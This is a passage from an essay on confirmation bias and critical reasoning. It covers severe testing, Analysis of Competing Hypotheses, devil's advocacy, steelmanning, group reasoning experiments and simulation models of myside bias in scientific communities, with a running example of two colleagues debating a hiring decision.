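It does matter what they would have done with an unwelcome result. If Ruth looks up three firms and mentions only one where the project finished on time, she would have such a firm to mention 99% of the time even if Omar is right. Her report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01 and should convince nobody. Omar could do the same by searching through 100 firms for a late project, because he would almost certainly find one even if Ruth is right. (Both figures assume that one firm's delays don't affect another's.)

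### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) builds a rival account of evidence around this kind of problem. Mayo assesses how well a claim has been tested rather than how probable it is. On this account, data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown it to be false if it were.

By this standard, an on-time project is a poor test of Ruth's claim. If she is wrong, the project had only a 20% chance of being late and exposing her mistake. If she can pick the best of three firms, the chance falls below 1%. The comparison with a senior engineer would expose the mistake 90% of the time.

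Mayo argues that a test is severe only if its method is capable of finding flaws. She is replying to some readers of Popper, who think it is enough that the person running the test sincerely tries to find them. Her point applies to critics as well. If one of Omar's arguments survives Ruth's scrutiny, it has passed a more severe test when her criterion is strict than when it is lenient, however sincere she is.

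Severity also depends on the exact conclusion drawn. Mayo imagines testing whether water is hotter than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The average of 100 measurements is 152, with a standard error of one degree. If the true temperature were 150 or less, the average would have been lower than this at least 98% of the time, so the claim that the water is above 150 has passed a severe test. The same data don't severely test the claim that it is above 153, because if the temperature were exactly 153, the average would be 152 or lower only 16% of the time.

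Mayo's blog post *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) describes a drug company whose trial finds no benefit. The chief executive orders analysts to search through subgroups of patients, and then through different measures of health, until something looks positive. Such a search would probably find a "benefit" even if the drug did nothing. Mayo concludes that the data are poor evidence for the claim even if it is true.

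Mayo thinks Bayesians, who measure evidence by likelihood ratios, can't explain this. Once the data are in, the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses is the same whether the analysts thought of their hypothesis beforehand or found it by searching. Bayesians can reply that most benefits found by searching were improbable to begin with, or they can treat the company's selective report as the evidence, as in the example of Ruth's three firms. Van Dongen and his colleagues agree that severity has no role once the results are known, but they think it matters when researchers choose what to test, because specific and risky predictions make a test more informative on average. Mayo objects that this changes the meaning of severity and leaves the original problem unsolved.

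Van Dongen and his colleagues also write that a single swan is enough for a stringent test of whether 90% of swans are white, if the alternative is that all swans are black. Mayo answers that a white swan refutes the alternative but does almost nothing to rule out 30%, 50% or any other percentage. Mayo seems to be right, and a Bayesian who included those other percentages among the hypotheses would agree.

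### Defeating an argument and refuting its conclusion

In public debate, critics mostly look for faults in other people's arguments rather than test their claims. Ruth did this when she found that the late project in Omar's memo was nearly finished before the senior engineer arrived.

A colleague starts out 50% confident that the firm should hire a senior engineer. Omar's story raises her confidence to 80%, and then she hears Ruth's objection. If the objection completely discredits the story, her confidence should return to 50%, but go no lower. To bring it below 50%, Ruth needs evidence against the conclusion itself, such as records showing that senior engineers got less done at similar firms. If such records were four times as likely to turn up when Omar is wrong as when he is right, they would lower her confidence from 50% to 20%.

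The value of defeating an argument therefore depends on how much people were relying on it. Ruth's objection moves this colleague by 30 points because Omar's story was the only argument she had heard. If she had heard three independent arguments, each as strong as Omar's story, her confidence would have been 98%, and defeating one of them would lower it only to 94%. Critics who refute only the weakest of an opponent's many arguments may therefore be right every time and still change very little. A chain of reasoning is more fragile, because refuting one step can undo all of it.

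Sometimes the failure of an argument does count against its conclusion. Omar has spent months looking for reasons to hire a senior engineer. Let's say he had a 60% chance of finding a sound argument if he is right and a 10% chance if he is wrong. If all his arguments turn out to be bad, the chance that he is right falls from 50% to 31%, because he would probably have found a sound one if he were right. But this inference works only if Omar looked hard and Ruth has examined his best arguments. This gives critics a reason beyond courtesy to meet Mill's demand that they learn the opposing case in its most persuasive form.

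Refuting a rival's conclusion is a bigger achievement than defeating an argument for it, but it may not strengthen one's own view much either. Suppose Ruth's plan to hire two juniors has a 50% chance of being the best, Omar's plan to hire a senior engineer has a 30% chance, and buying better software instead of hiring anyone has a 20% chance. If Ruth proves that Omar's plan is not the best, his 30% is divided between the other two in proportion to their original chances. Her plan rises to 50 / 70, or 71%, and the software rises to 29%. If she had forgotten about the software, she would have thought she had proved her case. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method for intelligence analysts, is meant to guard against this kind of mistake.

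Even the 71% assumes that the evidence against Omar's plan doesn't favour either of the other two. Ruth might have ruled out his plan by showing that the firm's projects run late because of its old software, not a shortage of engineers. If she is four times as likely to find this when software is the best plan as when juniors are, the probability that her own plan is best falls to 38%, and the probability for software rises to 62%. Like some of the people Kuhn interviewed, Ruth could correctly refute her rival without noticing that her point also counts against her own plan, and become more confident in it when she should become less confident.

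## Playing the critic of one's own view

Ruth didn't notice that her objection to Omar's plan also applied to her own, because she was looking for faults only in his. The obvious remedy is to look for faults in her own plan too. A firm that has no Omar could also appoint somebody to play his part. If either remedy works well, people need real opponents less than Farrell thinks.

### Considering the opposite

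Two of the psychologists behind the 1979 death penalty experiment later looked for a way to reduce the bias they had found. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments with a total of 150 participants. In the first, supporters and opponents of capital punishment again read mixed evidence about whether it deters murder, but this time some of them received one of two instructions, quoted in Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017). One asked people to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror weighing all the evidence. The other told people to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

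The appeal to fairness had no effect. People who received it still thought the study that agreed with them was better and reported more extreme views afterwards, while people who considered the opposite did neither.

The second experiment was about first impressions. People who want to find out whether someone is an extravert tend to ask questions that would make almost anyone sound like one, such as how they would liven up a party. Getting people to consider the opposite again helped more than asking them to be fair, and materials that drew attention to the opposite personality were enough to do this.

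People told to be fair probably believe they already are. The other instruction gives them something definite to do, and they can do it without first noticing that they are biased.

However, Lord and colleagues had no independent measure of which death penalty study was better. They could show that people had stopped applying a double standard, but not that people had become better at telling good evidence from bad, because people can also drop a double standard by being equally lenient with both sides.

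Later researchers found that the technique also works on other biases. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) mentioned a high or a low price to car mechanics and dealers, then asked them to value a used car. The experts' estimates shifted towards the price, but much less if the researchers had first asked them why it might be wrong. In *Multiple Explanation*, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that the alternative people consider needn't be the opposite of their own view, as long as it is plausible. That would suit Ruth, who needed to think of the software as well as Omar's plan.

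### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have turned the same idea into a written procedure. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Heuer thought analysts usually pick the answer they suspect is right and check whether the evidence supports it. It often does, but they fail to notice that most of that evidence supports other answers equally well.

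The procedure, known as ACH, has eight steps. Suppose Ruth wants to know why the firm's projects run late. She first lists every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues who see things differently. She drops a hypothesis only if the evidence counts against it, so she keeps any that merely lack support. Heuer's example of an unsupported hypothesis to keep is that an enemy is deceiving us, since a good deception leaves little evidence.

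Second, she lists the evidence, including her own assumptions and anything she would expect to see but doesn't. Third, she puts the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and works along each row, marking the evidence as consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis:

| Evidence | Too few engineers | Too little experience | Old software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every project overran last year | C | C | C |
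| Staff often work late | C | C | C |
| Larger teams overran just as much | I | C | C |
| Teams with a senior engineer overran just as much | C | I | C |
| Most of the lost time went on waiting for the software | I | I | C |
| Inconsistencies | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Fourth, Ruth reconsiders the hypotheses and deletes evidence that doesn't help her choose between them. She removes the first two rows, although she might have cited both in a memo asking for more staff. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have.

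Fifth, she works down the columns and tries to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies, here the old software, is probably the most likely. The number of Cs matters much less, because anyone can compile a long list of facts that fit a reasonable hypothesis. In the last three steps, she checks how much her conclusion depends on a few crucial items, reports how likely all the hypotheses are, and notes what future events would show she was wrong.

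Heuer's preference for inconsistent evidence comes from the asymmetry Popper described, and it has the same weakness. If one hypothesis makes a fact almost certain and another makes it only fairly likely, the fact gets a C in both columns, even though it favours the first. Heuer partly allowed for this by suggesting that analysts could write probabilities in the table instead of letters, and by telling them not to let the table dictate their conclusion.

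The most detailed test is in Dhami, Belton and Mandel's *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (2019). They randomly chose half of 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to receive half a day's training in ACH. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew 12 facts about him, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, as well as how common each was in every tribe and how large the tribes were. The right answer was Conda, with a probability of 46%.

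| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered which evidence was most useful for choosing between tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Took the sizes of the tribes into account | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 64% | 100% (of the 16 whose scoring was clear) |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

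The training clearly changed how the analysts worked, but it made no significant difference to how often they were right. The groups were too small to rule out a large effect, since a rough 95% interval runs from 24 percentage points worse to 29 points better.

The untrained analysts also showed little of the bias that the training was meant to correct. Of the 20 whose method was clear, 16 added up both supporting and conflicting evidence, and only four counted supporting evidence alone. The training persuaded few analysts to follow Heuer's rule. Only five of the 25 relied entirely on inconsistencies, and 19 added up both kinds of evidence.

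The task suited ACH poorly, because ACH has no step for considering how common each possibility is to begin with. An analyst who used all 12 facts perfectly but ignored the sizes of the tribes would have chosen Acanda, with a probability of 36%, over Conda, with 33%. But Acanda was the least likely answer, because only 5% of the population belonged to it. Counting inconsistencies does no better. If a fact counts against a tribe whenever it fits fewer than half of the tribe's members, Acanda, Bango and Conda tie with five inconsistencies each, and Dengo comes last with seven, although it was the second most likely answer. Such ties may help explain why 80% of the trained analysts ranked some tribes as equally likely, compared with 19% of the untrained analysts who ranked all four. Dhami and colleagues reply that real intelligence problems are even messier, and that they see no reason why ACH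 should help more there.

Other tests have mostly disappointed ACH's supporters:

- Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in people who had never worked as analysts, but not in those who had. They tested only 24 people, and the experienced ones were less biased to begin with.
- Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence of varying reliability and found no advantage for those who used ACH.
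- Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, had 191 law students investigate a suspect. Students mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, whether they had learned about ACH or only about bias in general.

Robert Folker of the US Air Force reported a more favourable result in 2000, when he found that ACH had significant advantages over less formal methods (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). But the *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), which covers six experiments, concludes that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm. One of the six tested the version that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches to intelligence staff and found no significant effect on how many people showed confirmation bias. David Mandel co-wrote this review and several of the experiments, so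 the negative verdicts are not fully independent.

Combining several people's judgements worked much better. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) took the probabilities given by the same 50 analysts and adjusted each analyst's figures to make them consistent, for instance so that the probabilities for the four tribes added up to 100%. They then combined the figures across analysts. This cut the error by 61% without requiring any criticism.

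### Appointed critics

An organisation can also appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's plan whether or not they believe their own criticism. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of laboratory studies, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. He found that people made better decisions when they received a plan with a devil's advocate's critique than when they received only an expert's recommendation. The evidence was less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which someone presents a rival plan built on opposite assumptions.

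Schwenk compared having a devil's advocate with having no critic. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Groups discussed how much compensation to award in a personal injury case, and one member of each group took a minority position, either sincerely or as a devil's advocate. Participants came up with more and better solutions after hearing a sincere dissenter than after hearing a devil's advocate, even one who they knew privately agreed with the assigned position.

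An argument seems to have less effect on listeners when the person making it is playing a role. Listeners may reasonably feel that they don't have to convince somebody who is only doing a job. In a related experiment, Nemeth and her colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of further reasons for the view they already held. However, these experiments did not measure whether people reached the right answer, and people can have more and better ideas without reaching it.

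Appointed critics seem able to argue as one-sidedly as sincere ones. Wolfe and Britt's students argued about as one-sidedly for a requirement they hated as for their real opinion, so Ruth could probably write a fierce attack on her own plan if the firm asked her to. She may be worse at judging which of her objections are serious, since she still expects the plan to survive them. Organisations that want criticism should therefore use people who already have doubts where they can, and appoint a critic only when everybody agrees.

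### Steelmanning

A straw man is a weak version of an opponent's argument that is easy to refute. Steelmanning means stating the opposing case at its strongest, and improving it if necessary, before answering it. Mill asked for nearly the same thing, and the reason for it is partly mathematical. We saw that Omar's failure to find a sound argument for hiring a senior engineer would lower the chance that he is right from 50% to 31%. If Ruth then searched too, with the same chances of success (60% if he is right and 10% if he is wrong), and also found none, that chance would fall to 16%.

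These figures assume that she tries as hard as he did and doesn't just repeat his search. If a half-hearted search gives her only a 15% chance of finding a sound argument when he is right, failing to find one lowers the figure from 31% to 30%. She would learn almost nothing, though she might well feel she had been generous to the other side.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people who steelman an argument reach more accurate conclusions than people who simply criticise it. The closest evidence is mixed. Perkins's short course taught students to look for opposing arguments, but few of the students he interviewed changed their minds after thinking of strong objections.

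Steelmanning can also fail because Ruth may replace Omar's argument with one that makes more sense to her and refute that instead. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, crediting the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, recommends that critics first restate an opponent's position so well that the opponent thanks them for it. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed a stricter test, in which people try to pass as supporters of a view they reject. Both proposals rely on people on the other side to judge whether the critic has succeeded, so they work only if such people are available.

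### Training people or letting them argue

Mercier and Farrell think that arguing with others does more good than any of these exercises. The philosopher Jeffrey Maynes instead wants critical thinking courses to teach students when to use techniques such as considering the opposite. Dacey (2020), in *Come Now, Let Us Reason Together*, examines a problem that Maynes raised for his own approach. If Mercier and Sperber are right, a group benefits when its members argue hard for different positions, because it hears a wider range of arguments. Training people out of their bias could therefore leave the group worse off.

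Maynes replied that this benefit goes to the group, whereas a course should help each student to find the truth. Dacey thinks this contrast is mostly false, because when a group settles a question by argument, its members usually learn both the answer and the reasons for it. There are exceptions, such as a crowd at a fair whose guesses at an ox's weight average out to the right figure but who never hear the average. Dacey also doesn't assume that bias is always good for groups, since people who are all biased in the same direction only reinforce one another.

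Some good evidence supports training. Dhami and colleagues cite research by Carey Morewedge and others in which people played a video game that measured their confirmation bias, explained it and let them practise. One session reduced the bias for at least two months. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, then tested such training on business students, who decided in an ordinary class exercise whether a racing team should compete. Students who had already been trained were less likely to choose the inferior option that the case seemed to support, although nobody had told them that the training and the exercise were connected.

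However, Dacey cites a review by J. A. Morris, who concluded that letting students argue with one another reduces myside bias more than teaching them about arguments or reminding them to include objections. The philosophers Tim Kenyon and Guillaume Beaulac also doubt that people can apply such techniques without help when it matters, because a biased person usually notices nothing wrong. Kenyon and Beaulac would rather teach people to set up procedures that work even if the bias remains. For example, a hiring committee that removes names from applications can reach a fair decision without its members becoming less sexist.

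The two approaches overlap more than the dispute suggests. Dacey argues that considering the opposite works because it imitates a conversation with someone who disagrees. Merely expecting a conversation can also make people criticise their own views. In research by Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, people who knew they would have to justify their views anticipated more objections, particularly if they didn't know what their audience thought and had not yet taken a position in public. It would help Ruth to arrange a meeting with colleagues whose views she doesn't know before she tells anybody what she wants.

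Philosophers have had a similar debate about reflection, meaning stopping to ask whether one has good reasons for a belief. In his 2012 book *On Reflection*, Hilary Kornblith argued that reflection is much less valuable than philosophers have assumed. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, separates two arguments in his critique. The first is that people can't assess their reasons because they don't know what those reasons are. In one experiment, shoppers chose the stockings at the right-hand end of a display four times as often as those at the left, but explained their choice by the knit or the workmanship. The second is that reflection seldom changes anyone's mind for the better. People mostly congratulate themselves on what they already believe, and may end up more dogmatic.

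Ambardekar answers the first argument with the example of a detective who suspects the butler without knowing why. The detective can still go through the evidence again, notice that it points to the businessman, and change his mind. This may be why considering the opposite works better than trying to be fair. Ruth only has to find out whether she would have accepted the same story about a senior engineer, not what made her favour the juniors.

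For the sake of argument, Ambardekar accepts that the second argument applies to people who reflect alone, but denies that it applies to people who reflect together, because they meet more disagreement, find it harder to ignore, and are better at finding faults in other people's beliefs than in their own. The third reason rests partly on the selective laziness experiments, which give only modest support to the idea that people judge other people's arguments better than their own. The first two don't require people to be better judges, only to raise the objections that people like Perkins's students don't mention until pressed.

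Kornblith's second argument also seems too sweeping, even for people thinking alone. Lord and colleagues gave people a single instruction, with no opponent present, and it changed how they judged evidence. But the researchers supplied that instruction at the right moment, whereas Ruth would have to remember it herself while reading a story she sees no reason to doubt. That is difficult, but when all her colleagues agree with her, she may hear no objections except her own.

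## How groups gain from members who criticise one another

People have less need to criticise their own plans if others in their group do it for them. Mercier and Sperber think that groups divide the work this way. Each member argues for the view they already hold, so together they make the case for every side. Members then look for flaws in the cases they disagree with, drop the arguments that fail and adopt the ones that survive. A good argument can therefore win over a whole group even if only one person thought of it.

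### The selection task

Some striking evidence for this comes from the selection task, another of Peter Wason's puzzles. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose just A, or A and 4, although the 4 can't refute the rule whatever is on its back. They don't think of the 7, which could refute it.

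Between 10% and 20% of college students solve the task alone. In 1998 the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil had students discuss it in groups of five or six, and 70% to 80% got it right.

If 10% to 20% of people can solve a problem alone, 41% to 74% of groups of five or six will include at least one person who can. For 70% to 80% of the groups to solve it, they must have adopted the right answer nearly every time a member had it, and some probably worked it out when no member had it at first.

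Cooperation may not be essential to these gains. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* (2007), Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu replaced discussion with competitive auctions, and people learned to solve the selection task as well as they did in ordinary groups. The researchers attributed this to feedback from payoffs and the pooling of information, so groups can gain in ways that have little to do with argument.

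### Arguments or confidence

A group might also choose the right answer just because the person who has it sounds the most certain. In 1997 Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. The pairs adopted the more confident person's answer in all 24 cases where it was right, and in seven of the 12 cases where it was wrong.

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) first asked 42 people at a university in Paris three trick questions, such as what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. (The answer is 5 cents, not 10.) After each question, participants read a short explanation that somebody else had given, printed to remove any sign of the arguer's confidence. Participants who were wrong and read an argument for the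 right answer switched to it in 18 of 40 cases. In the 35 cases where participants were right and read an argument for the wrong answer, nobody switched.

This doesn't prove that they could judge arguments, because the people who resisted the bad arguments had already solved the problem. Another of the experiments is more convincing. It used a puzzle in which Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that there is no way to tell, but in fact somebody must be. An unmarried Linda would have Paul looking at her, and a married Linda would herself be looking at Patrick. Of 50 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 21 switched when they read this argument alongside one for their own answer.

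The researchers then asked 30 other people whether a married person was looking at another married person. This time there really is no way to tell, and 26 people said so. Only one of the 26 switched after reading the same two arguments. Both groups had started with the same answer and read the same words, so people were evidently responding to the logic.

These figures give a d' of about 1.6, compared with 0.6 or 0.7 in the selective laziness experiments. The estimate is rough, because only one person accepted the bad argument, which fitted the new question so badly that it was easy to reject. People were also very strict, since more than half rejected a simple proof that they were wrong.

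In the largest version of this experiment, 39% of the 166 people with the usual wrong answer switched after encountering a good argument. Those who had been surest of their answer were as likely to switch as the rest, and people who thought highly of their own reasons were more likely to switch than those who didn't (46% compared with 30%).

Finally, the researchers let people talk. They gave the Linda problem to 98 Swiss students and three arithmetic problems to 151 French ten-year-olds, who worked alone and then in groups of three to five:

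| Problem | Right alone | Right after discussion | Groups that chose the right answer when a member already had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda problem (students) | 22% | 63% | 11 of 11 |
| First arithmetic problem (children) | 7% | 31% | 6 of 6 |
| Second arithmetic problem (children) | 13% | 61% | 8 of 9 |
| Third arithmetic problem (children) | 25% | 56% | 8 of 13 |

On the first three problems in the table, there were 16 groups in which somebody was right but somebody else was the most confident, and 15 of those groups chose the right answer. In five of the student groups, one person convinced all the others, who had agreed on the same wrong answer. The perfect score for students leaves out one group that chose the wrong answer even though a member had solved the problem. That group argued that widowers and people in civil unions don't clearly count as married or unmarried, which is a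 reasonable objection to the puzzle.

Many people also understood the answer they adopted. Afterwards, 39% of the students solved two new problems of the same type on their own. Children who had come across the right answer in their group did about as well on new problems as children who had heard the experimenter explain it.

On the third arithmetic problem, however, which was about a stamp collector who buys and sells, confident children often won the argument even when they were wrong. Trouche, Sander and Mercier suspect that children who understood the problem found it hard to contradict a confident classmate. So a group can reject the right answer even when one of its members can prove it.

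### Questions without provable answers

Psychologists call problems like these intellective, meaning that people can demonstrate the answer using rules of logic or mathematics that everyone accepts. A member who has the right answer must be able to demonstrate it to convince the others, who must know enough to follow. Iris Levin and Sara Druyan gave children a physics problem that required them to distinguish between two kinds of speed, a difference they had probably never learned about. Discussion left more of the children with the wrong answer.

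Judgmental questions, which nobody can settle by proof, are at the other extreme. Asher Koriat found that he could reproduce the results of group discussion on questions about perception, and even general knowledge, by adding up individual answers and giving more weight to confident ones. Discussing such questions may therefore achieve little more than a weighted vote would.

Most political questions are closer to the judgmental end. Omar could demonstrate the answer about Linda, but he can't demonstrate in the same way that the firm should hire a senior engineer. Any argument he gives depends on premises that Ruth can dispute, such as how much supervision beginners need. They may also want different things, and a valid argument about how to finish projects sooner won't persuade someone who cares more about training young engineers.

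The participants in these experiments also had no strong feelings about the answer, unlike many of the students whom Edwards and Smith asked about the death penalty. Few arguments about the death penalty convince people immediately, but Trouche, Sander and Mercier suggest that the argument they used was simple enough to convince some people before they thought of objections.

### Groups that already agree

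If everybody in a group is on the same side, nobody plays Omar's part and bad arguments go unchecked. But a like-minded group can go wrong even if all its arguments are sound. Suppose Ruth and three allies each know two arguments for hiring the juniors and one against. No two people know the same argument, and each argument doubles the odds for the side it supports. Starting from even odds, each of the four should be 67% confident that hiring the juniors is right. They then meet, and everyone mentions only their arguments in favour. Each now knows eight arguments for and one against, and will be 99% confident if they don't allow for what the others left out.

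Meanwhile, Omar and three allies, with the same number of arguments on the opposite side, become 99% confident in the senior engineer. Between them, the eight colleagues know 12 arguments for each plan, so if they shared everything they would all be at 50%. Both groups become overconfident without anyone lying or making a bad argument, because they leave out the arguments that an opponent would have mentioned.

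de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, propose that people prepare for a meeting by writing down their own ideas, having a language model help them put the ideas more persuasively, and then having it raise objections. They haven't tested this. They also warn that people may defer to the model instead of thinking for themselves, and they would leave the real disagreement to the group.

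### When everyone argues for their own side

The effect of biased arguing on a whole community is hard to predict, because one person's bias may cancel another's. *An Agent-Based Model of MySide Bias in Scientific Debates* (Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a computer simulation of ten scientists debating two rival theories.

Each theory rests on five central arguments. The researchers represent every argument as a node and draw an arrow from one argument to another if the first attacks the second. For example, Alfred Wegener argued that the continents must once have been joined because their coasts fit together like a jigsaw puzzle. A critic could reply that the edges don't match, which attacks Wegener's argument. Wegener could answer that erosion explains the mismatch, which attacks the reply. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if every attack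 on it has been defeated. Here nothing attacks the point about erosion, so the critic's reply falls and Wegener's argument stands again.

Every argument has a strength, S(a), between 0 and 1, which the scientists can't see. The five central arguments for a theory are equally strong, so one theory can be objectively better than the other. At each step, every scientist picks an argument at random and tries to find an attack on it. The chance of success is:

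1 − S(a)

Strong arguments are therefore hard to attack, and the attacks scientists do find on them are usually weak. When one scientist finds an attack, every other scientist who knows the attacked argument has a 50% chance of hearing about it. Each scientist then counts the central arguments that still stand for each theory and prefers the theory with more. If there is a tie, they keep their current preference.

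To add myside bias, the researchers subtract a fixed amount from the chance when the argument favours the scientist's own theory, and add the same amount when it favours the other theory. The chance can't go below 0 or above 1. With a bias of 0.3:

| Strength of the argument | Chance of finding an attack without bias | With bias, if the argument favours one's own theory | With bias, if it favours the other theory |
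|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

These scientists never find a flaw in a strong argument for their own theory. They find more flaws in opposing arguments, but the increase is no larger for weak arguments than for strong ones. Most of the experiments on belief and argument quality also suggest that disagreement makes people harsher without making them better at telling weak arguments from strong ones.

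In unbiased communities, most scientists on average ended up preferring the stronger theory, whichever theory they had started with. Biased communities did worse, because they tended to keep whichever theory had been more popular at the start. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues found a formula that predicts the final result from the starting conditions. As long as none of the chances reaches 0 or 1, it implies that bias changes how much stronger a theory seems to the community by:

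2 × bias × (share who start out for the theory − share who start out against it)

If nine of the ten scientists start out for a theory and the bias is 0.3, the theory gains 2 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.48. This is a huge advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives the following averages when the theory is really weaker than its rival by 0.2:

| Scientists who start out for the weaker theory | Average number for it at the end, without bias | With a bias of 0.3 |
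|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 9.3 |

The figures are approximate, because the formula comes from fitting a curve to the simulations, but they show how much depends on the initial split. If the community starts out evenly divided, the two biases cancel out and the stronger theory does as well as it would without them. The researchers also proved this for the first step of a debate between two scientists whose theories have one central argument each. In that case, bias makes it more likely that each theory receives one attack, and less likely that one theory receives two.

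Biased communities were also less polarised, meaning that the smaller camp tended to be smaller relative to the larger one, but this isn't really an advantage. Biased scientists were no more likely to reach a consensus, but they hardly ever left one, because once they all preferred the same theory, almost nobody found anything wrong with it. They could therefore get stuck on the weaker theory.

The researchers also tried giving the community shared standards, which filter out weak arguments before most people hear them, much as peer review is supposed to do. At its strictest, the filter had an 80% chance of blocking an argument of strength 0.2 and a 20% chance of blocking one of strength 0.8. The filter reduced the harm when the bias was strong, but made almost no difference when the bias was mild or the theories were about equally good. Even the strictest filter did not remove the advantage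 of the theory that started with more support, so it helped less than an even split did.

### When stubbornness keeps an idea alive

The philosophers Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor reached a more optimistic conclusion with a model they published in 2024. *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026) explains a version in which people choose between option A, which works 49.9% of the time, and option B, which works 50% of the time, but nobody knows these rates. In each round, everyone tries the option they think is better 1,000 times and reports the results to the others.

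With 1,000 tries, chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.6 percentage points, 16 times the real difference. An unlucky run can therefore convince everybody that B is worse. They then stop trying B, so they get no new evidence that could correct their mistake.

Gabriel and O'Connor add confirmation bias by letting people ignore results that seem unlikely to them. The chance that a person accepts someone else's result is λ^t, where λ is how probable the person thought that result was, and t is how intolerant they are. For example, someone who thought a result had a 10% chance accepts it 56% of the time if t is 0.25, but only 18% if t is 0.75. People always accept their own results.

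The more intolerant the members were, the more often the group agreed on B. Supporters of B gave it up less easily after a bad run, so the group kept testing both options for longer. Something similar may have happened in medicine. According to Daily Nous' *Some Virtues Become Vices When Too Many People Possess Them* (2024), the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers survived because a few scientists refused to give it up when Walter Palmer, who had used the wrong stain, couldn't find the bacteria in his samples.

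This persistence delays agreement. Every unbiased group agreed within 10,000 rounds, but some of the most biased groups still disagreed after 30,000. While a group disagrees, some members keep using the worse option, so a group that needs a decent answer soon may be better off without the bias. Bias also adds little when the options differ more or people collect more data, because most groups then find the right answer without it.

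The benefit also depends on people listening at least occasionally. In another version, people reject any result whose probability falls below a fixed threshold. Some groups split permanently into two camps, each ignoring all the evidence that could change its mind. When the threshold is high, fewer people end up with the right answer than in unbiased groups.

### Why the models disagree

Bias has different effects in the two models. In Gabriel and O'Connor's model, people learn about an option only while somebody is using it. The main danger is that everyone gives up on the better option too early, and stubborn people prevent this. In the model by Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues, anybody can examine any argument, including arguments for a theory that nobody believes any more. Unbiased scientists keep testing both theories after reaching a consensus, so the community doesn't need stubborn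 members to keep a theory under consideration. Bias only gives the more popular theory an advantage and discourages people from questioning it.

The two models also differ in where bias occurs. The scientists in the debate model produce one-sided arguments but judge the result of the debate fairly, as Mercier and Sperber's theory implies, whereas the people in Gabriel and O'Connor's model report everything they find but judge other people's results unfairly. Real people seem to be biased in both ways. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues suspect that if the scientists in their debate model were also reluctant to change their minds, the community might become more polarised and the initial split might matter even more.

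Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the results of such models. In a talk at LSE, the philosopher Kevin Zollman presented a model in which biased scientists did better than unbiased ones, but slight changes to their social structure turned an excellent community into an abysmal one. *Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (2022) models people who interpret ambiguous evidence for themselves, alongside evidence that is clear. Biased people can then only agree on a biased opinion, and even people who interpret ambiguous evidence impartially fail to learn the truth in the long run. Political evidence is often ambiguous, so this is a reason not to expect too much from stubbornness in politics.

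### Individual vices and group virtues

Some philosophers had already argued that a bias can be bad for a person but good for a group. In *Mandevillian Intelligence*, Smart (2018) named the idea after Bernard Mandeville, who wrote in 1705 about a beehive that prospers because of its members' vices.

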